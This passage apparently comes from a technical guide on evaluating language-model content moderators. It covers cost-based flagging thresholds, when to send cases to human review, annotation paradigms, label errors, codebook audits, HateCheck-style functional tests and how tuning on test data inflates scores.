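F1 is harder to keep high when fewer items are unsafe, which explains some of the fall in scores that Ding and colleagues treat as a sign that a model copes badly with changes in strictness. Comparing models at the same strictness level avoids this problem, and FlexGuard's 11-point lead over Qwen3Guard at the loose level is substantial. But FlexGuard was trained on the same severity scale that defines the benchmark. A language model also drafted the benchmark's labels before people corrected them, and the same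 model may have scored FlexGuard's training data.

Strictness levels can't replace a written policy, because a single risk score ranks all content in one order. Among the image policies that Song and colleagues tested, the policy for social media sharing allows a selfie and blocks a passport, while the policy for identity checks allows the passport and blocks the selfie. No threshold on a single score can produce both results.

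### Setting a threshold from the costs of errors

Llama Guard 3's strict score on FlexBench is exactly what a model would get by flagging everything, so tuning for F1 probably produced a threshold at which the model flagged every item. An operator can avoid such results by deciding how serious each type of error is.

Let *p* be the calibrated probability that a post is unsafe. Leaving the post up costs *p* × c_miss on average, and removing it costs (1 − *p*) × c_false, where c_miss and c_false are the costs of a missed violation and a false alarm. Removal is cheaper when

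*p* > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

If flagging a harmless post is as bad as missing a harmful one, the threshold for flagging is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.1. Suicide threats and mild insults should therefore have different thresholds, even when the same model scores both. These thresholds are only correct if the model's probabilities are calibrated. An overconfident model will score some posts below 0.1 that have a much higher chance of being harmful.

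Costs also affect the choice of model. Hu compares moderators by

*R* = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

where π is the share of posts that are harmful, FA is the false positive rate, Miss is the share of harmful posts missed, and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. The table applies this formula to Safety-Flag's error rates with π at 2.7%, the share of unsafe posts in the random Bluesky sample.

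| Moderator | False positive rate | Harmful posts missed | Cost per post, λ = 1 | Cost per post, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.110 | 0.241 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.183 | 0.204 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.267 | 0.285 |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 100% | 0.027 | 0.270 |

When misses and false positives count equally, OLMo has the lowest total error of the three models, but having no moderator at all produces a quarter as much error. When a miss counts ten times as much as a false positive, Qwen2.5-32B becomes the best choice. Safety-Flag deliberately includes harmless items that look harmful, so false positive rates on ordinary posts would probably be lower.

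### When to send a case to a person

Human review is a third option. Suppose a miss costs $9, a false alarm costs $1, a review costs $0.50, and the reviewer is always right.

| Probability that the post is unsafe | Leave it up | Remove it | Ask a person | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.27 | $0.97 | $0.50 | Leave it up |
| 20% | $1.80 | $0.80 | $0.50 | Ask a person |
| 70% | $6.30 | $0.30 | $0.50 | Remove it |

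Review is the cheapest option for posts the model scores between about 6% and 50%. This range isn't centred on 50%, where the model is least certain, because misses cost much more than false alarms. If a review cost more than $0.90, no post would be worth sending to a person.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) train a second, simpler model to estimate the chance that the moderating model's label is right. Its inputs include token probabilities and the moderating model's stated confidence. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the case goes to a person. Across models from the Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen families, they report a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than any single confidence measure gave. They report results only for direct answers because step-by-step reasoning inflated the moderating model's confidence.

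Their cost formula overstates the benefit of review. It adds a cost for every error the system lets through and subtracts the same amount for every error a person catches, so it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. They set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error, so review should be worthwhile when the chance of a wrong label exceeds 64%. Their formula puts that threshold at 32%.

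The moderator can indicate why a case is uncertain, which is the more widely useful part of the design. Besides answering "yes" or "no", it can mark the evidence as inconclusive, for example because a video has no transcript, or mark the definition as inconclusive because the policy doesn't cover the case. Bachar and colleagues send cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and use gaps in the definition to prompt policy changes. A reviewer can settle one post that the policy doesn't cover, but similar posts will keep needing review until someone rewrites the definition.

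## Reference labels and testing a label system before use

An operator scores a definition, a set of examples or a threshold by comparing the model's answers with reference labels. The score therefore depends on who assigned those labels and what instructions they followed.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight models on reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. At least five annotators from the relevant community judged each of 300 posts. The models agreed poorly with the annotators, with kappas from −0.10 to 0.30. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, because the annotators and Llama Guard 3 were judging different things. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, whereas Llama Guard 3 gave only its usual safe/unsafe verdict, and Chance and Chang counted "unsafe" as "derogatory".

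### One written rule or many opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In prescriptive annotation, annotators all apply one written rule, whatever they think of it. In descriptive annotation, they give their own opinions, and their disagreements are part of the data.

The same paper reports an experiment in which 60 annotators, in three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two annotators.

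| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition produced no more agreement than asking annotators for their opinions. An operator that gives annotators a one-line definition may therefore be scoring its model largely against the annotators' personal views.

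A platform that enforces a policy needs prescriptive labels, which annotators assign by following its guidelines. If they disagree, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the platform can fix both problems. Descriptive labels record annotators' own judgments, so two people can disagree without either being wrong, and a majority vote discards that disagreement. These labels are more useful earlier, when a platform is deciding what its rule should be. High agreement doesn't make a rule good. For example, annotators could apply a ban on all slurs almost perfectly, but the platform would still be removing reclaimed slurs.

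Unclear rules affect models and people in similar ways. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) and 13 language models used the same written instructions to label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Agreement among the three researchers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, averaged 0.61 on the seven more reliable tasks and 0.28 on the other seven. For all but the weakest model, agreement with people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 on the more reliable tasks and from 0.29 to 0.44 on the others. A model that disagrees with one person's label on a hard text may be doing no worse than a second person would.

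In one study, the researchers wrote clearer definitions and added rules for mixed cases, which raised their own agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64. They were relabelling texts they had already seen, using rules they had written, so other people's agreement would probably rise less. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions.

### How label errors cap a perfect score

Annotators also make mistakes when the rule is clear. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of test labels are wrong, on average, across ten widely used datasets. Even an error rate this low can make an F1 score unreliable when violations are rare.

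Suppose 270 of 10,000 posts are unsafe and annotators mislabel 3.3% of each class. They miss nine unsafe posts and mark 321 safe ones as unsafe. The table compares a perfect model with one that shares about half the annotators' mistakes.

| | Perfect model | Model that shares mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe posts flagged (of 270) | 270 | 266 |
| Safe posts flagged (of 9,730) | 0 | 160 |
| F1 against the truth | 1.00 | 0.76 |
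| F1 against the reference labels | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The perfect model scores far lower than the second model because 321 of its correct decisions count as misses under the reference labels. Its accuracy is still 96.7%, so the highest score a perfect model can get depends on the measure as well as on the label errors. The second model could easily exist, since the same word may mislead both a model and an annotator.

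Label errors matter more as models improve. If a model scores 95% accuracy and 3.3% of the labels are wrong, bad labels could account for up to two thirds of its apparent errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used automated judges to correct the labels in ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images for testing image recognition, and this raised the best model's measured accuracy from 42.5% to 53.0%.

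### Whether a label measures the harm it names

Annotators can apply a rule consistently and still miss the harm the platform wants to detect. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that agreement with human annotators is evidence only of reliability, not of construct validity, which is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it stands for. A model may reach the right label through a surface feature that usually accompanies the concept.

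People can take the same shortcut. Pita describes a study in which people and a language model read speed-dating transcripts and rated the daters' attraction to each other. The human and model ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the pair exchanged contact details. Both people and the model treated negative words as signs of rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction.

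For a harassment label, construct validity has three parts that a forum can check:

- **Coverage.** The label should catch every kind of harassment in the policy. If 90% of harassing posts are insults, a model that catches all the insults and no calls to pester anyone has a recall of 90%. Only separate recall figures reveal the gap.
- **Separation.** The label should leave out harsh reviews, friendly teasing and swearing at nobody in particular. A model that simply detects rude words would do well on insults and fail here.
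- **Agreement with an independent measure.** The forum could check whether the people targeted by flagged posts block the author more often than the recipients of other posts do. The match won't be perfect, since people also block bores.

Errors can also depend on who is speaking. In Chance and Chang's test, nearly all the kappas for the n-word were negative, meaning there was less agreement than expected at random, while agreement was highest for the b-word. A single average across words would hide how badly the models handled language reclaimed by Black communities.

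Pita proposes grain calibration, a method for showing how a model reaches its labels. As in *xList-Hate*, the model answers a separate question about each condition, but it also quotes the words that justify each answer, and the rule for combining the answers has weights fitted to human labels. For harassment, the questions might include whether the post identifies a person and whether it attacks that person or their work. If nearly all the weight fell on a question about insulting words, the label would be measuring rudeness rather than harassment.

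The method is still a proposal, and Pita presents no new data. Because the weights come from human labels, any shortcut the annotators took could also affect the rule. Paschalides and colleagues found that splitting up a definition can also reduce accuracy. Swapped-label tests are easier to run, but they check only whether a model relies on category names.

### Auditing a codebook through its errors

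When a model's answer differs from the reference label, the cause may be the model, the written rule or the label itself. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) presents an audit for telling these causes apart. In one of its two codebooks, the written rules evidently left out distinctions that the original coders had learned. Those coders reached an agreement of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but other people working from the published text reached only about 0.43.

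One codebook sorts statements about European summits into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and neutral description. The other covers 12 kinds of political violence in Pakistan. Tai and Li used 172 development documents and 321 held-out documents for the summits, and 573 development documents and 1,045 held-out documents for Pakistan. Llama-3.3-70B labelled all of them without being given examples.

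The first step of the audit is to look for categories with an unusually low F1 or a large gap between precision and recall, and the second is to check which categories the model confuses with each other. For each major error pattern, a researcher then reads five of the affected documents, or up to ten if the cause is unclear, and sorts the disagreements as follows.

| What the written rule supports | Cause | Response |
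|---|---|---|
| Clearly the reference label | Model error | Leave the codebook alone |
| Clearly the model's label, or similar documents have conflicting reference labels | Reference-label problem | Record it without changing the rule |
| Neither label clearly, but clarifying the existing rules would settle it | Repairable codebook defect | Rewrite the entry |
| Neither label, and only a new criterion would settle it | New rule needed | Ask a subject expert |

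A pattern leads to a rewrite only if the same faulty clause explains most of the documents reviewed.

In the Pakistan data, the model did worst on the category OTHER, with an F1 of 0.40, and labeled 30% of OTHER documents as ASSASSINATION. Tai and Li found a defect in each category's definition. The definition of OTHER covered little more than events that fit nowhere else and gave few positive conditions for using it. The definition of ASSASSINATION required deliberate targeting, but a clarification extended it to any body found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li rewrote OTHER to state when it applies and limited the clause about bodies to victims who were deliberately targeted.

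The model's recall for government attacks on civilians was only 46% because the reference labels were inconsistent. Tai and Li list six very similar reports of security forces attacking or destroying hideouts and houses. Three are labeled as attacks on civilians and three as attacks on armed groups. The model labeled all six as attacks on armed groups. No wording of the rule could reproduce both sets of labels, so Tai and Li left it unchanged.

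The third defect was in the summit codebook, where one clause treated statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as neutral description, while other guidance allowed statements about the future to count as claiming credit. Under the new wording, a "must" or "should" statement is neutral only if it credits no specific actor.

The main audit found three repairable defects and one problem with the reference labels. Tai and Li assign causes to whole patterns of disagreement and do not count individual disagreements by cause, so the share of errors due to the model remains unknown. The table shows F1 before and after the rewrites.

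| Category | Development documents | Held-out documents |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan: OTHER | 0.404 to 0.569 | 0.429 to 0.535 |
| Pakistan: ASSASSINATION | 0.621 to 0.686 | 0.746 to 0.779 |
| Pakistan: RIOT (entry unchanged) | 0.667 to 0.764 | 0.725 to 0.771 |
| Pakistan: average of 12 categories | 0.720 to 0.753 | 0.731 to 0.734 |
| Summits: sharing credit | 0.674 to 0.750 | 0.589 to 0.653 |
| Summits: neutral description | 0.683 to 0.684 | 0.623 to 0.605 |
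| Summits: average of 4 categories | 0.711 to 0.733 | 0.651 to 0.679 |

Results for OTHER clearly improved on held-out documents, and so did results for RIOT, because the model labeled fewer riots as OTHER. The Pakistan average barely changed, partly because recall for attacks on civilians fell from 33% to 26%. The same rewrites also improved results for OTHER and RIOT with a second model, Gemma-4-31B, which suggests that the defects were in the text rather than specific to Llama.

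The original summit codebook doesn't cover statements that credit both the speaker's government and the EU for the same outcome. Another rewrite added a clause counting these as shared credit, which raised Gemma's F1 for that category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. By the audit's criteria, this looks more like a case that needs a new rule than a repairable defect.

The sorting also depends on a researcher's judgement of whether a rule is clear, and the researcher can see which label came from the model. Hiding the labels' sources would be an easy safeguard. Tai and Li acknowledge that a higher F1 means only that the model reproduces the reference labels better, which doesn't make the new rule right.

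### Testing one feature at a time

An audit starts from errors on collected texts, while a functional test uses short texts written to check one ability. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) listed 59 candidate abilities, drawn from earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. They kept 29 for which they could write cases with clear labels.

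Eighteen of the tests contain hateful texts. The other 11 contain harmless ones that differ as little as possible from a hateful case, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked each of the 3,901 cases. The team dropped the disputed cases and others made from the same templates, 173 in total, so some studies use the remaining 3,728.

Scoring each type of test case separately can reveal failures that an average hides. In December 2020, Google Jigsaw's Perspective tool classified 76.6% of HateCheck's test cases correctly. It caught every direct threat but left unflagged only 3.8% of the non-hateful sentences that negate a hateful phrase, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". It had apparently learned to react to the hateful phrase and ignore the negation.

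Tests need cases on both sides of a label's boundary. When Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed slurs don't violate it, F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. A test containing only reclaimed slurs would not have shown the unwanted drop for derogatory posts.

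Passing a functional test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. The number of cases can also exaggerate how much a test covers. HateCheck's 133 cases of negated hate appear to be 19 sentences, each repeated for seven groups. HateCheck leaves out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, so it can't show how a model handles such borderline posts. Some tests also don't work in other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, drops reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

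### One revision cycle for a harassment policy

Suppose a forum starts with OpenAI's definition of harassment, which Chance and Chang quote as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target". The definition is circular because it defines harassment as "harassing language", and "any target" could include a bus company. The figures in this example are invented.

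The forum collects 800 posts, including enough reported posts that about 20% should be harassment. It randomly assigns 300 to development and holds out the other 500 for testing. Tai and Li's rough guide for sizing the held-out set is that detecting a fix for an error that affects a share *p* of a category's posts takes about 8/*p* posts from that category. If an error affects 8% of harassing posts, detecting a fix therefore takes about 100 harassing posts, which the 500 held-out posts should contain.

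In double annotation, two people separately label the 300 development posts using only the written policy. Each flags 75 posts, and they agree on 250, for a kappa of 0.56. The model then labels the same posts, and its labels differ from theirs on 12 of the posts they agreed on. Together with the 50 posts they disagreed on, this makes 62 to review. Binocular labelling could find further ambiguities by comparing labels under two wordings of the policy.

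**Disagreement review.** The forum sorts the 62 posts in the way that Tai and Li recommend.

| Cause | Posts | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | 10 | The model flags "Dana, you monster, you fixed it in a day!" | Add similar posts to the functional tests |
| Reference-label problem | 9 | An annotator overlooks an insult at the end of a long post | Correct the label |
| Repairable defect | 31 | Annotators disagree about insults aimed at companies | Rewrite the definition |
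| New rule needed | 12 | Someone keeps sending polite messages after a request to stop | Ask whoever is responsible for the policy |

**Rewrite.** The forum decides that unwanted messages count once the recipient has asked the author to stop. Its new definition reads:

> Harassment means insulting or threatening an identifiable person, urging others to pester such a person, or contacting someone again after they have asked you to stop. A person is identifiable if the post names, tags or replies to them. Harsh criticism of someone's work, a company or a public body is not harassment.

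The clause about repeated contact works only if the model has the earlier request, so the forum also has to include previous messages in the prompt. The forum then corrects the labels on the development posts to match the new definition and tests the new policy on those posts.

For the final test, two people who took no part in the discussion label the 500 held-out posts under the new policy, and a third settles their disagreements. The forum runs the model on these posts with each version of the policy.

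| Posts | Policy | Harassment caught | Allowed posts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Draft | 44 of 60 | 32 of 240 | 0.65 |
| Development | Rewritten | 54 of 60 | 8 of 240 | 0.89 |
| Held-out | Draft | 74 of 100 | 52 of 400 | 0.65 |
| Held-out | Rewritten | 82 of 100 | 24 of 400 | 0.80 |

The forum should report 0.80. The rewrite more than halved false alarms on the held-out posts. The evidence that it improved recall is weaker, because a gain of eight posts is about the smallest that Tai and Li's rule would detect, and the rule would detect it only if the rewrite caused no new misses.

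### Why tuning on the test set inflates the result

The score of 0.89 is too high because the forum wrote its new clauses to fix errors on those same posts. Only some of the fixes will work on other posts.

Choosing between wordings has a similar effect even if nobody reads the posts. Suppose the forum tries 20 wordings on 200 posts, and each has a true accuracy of 80%. The standard deviation of the measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. If the wordings made independent errors, the best of the 20 would score about 85% on average, five points above its true accuracy by luck alone. Wordings of the same policy share many of their errors, so the actual gap would be smaller.

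Few-shot examples can leak answers more directly. If the example library contains a test post or a near copy of one, the model may see the right label in its prompt. The forum should remove such posts from the library before testing.

The inflation varies between datasets. In Tai and Li's Pakistan data, the gain for OTHER fell from 0.164 on the development documents to 0.106 on the held-out ones, and the average gain over all categories fell from 0.032 to 0.003. In the summit data, the average gain was slightly larger on the held-out documents (0.029 against 0.023). Tai and Li made only one targeted change there, so they had little opportunity to overfit.

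A held-out set gives a fair score only while its results don't influence the policy. If the forum reads the 18 missed posts and rewrites the definition again, those 500 posts become development data, and the next version must be tested on a fresh set.
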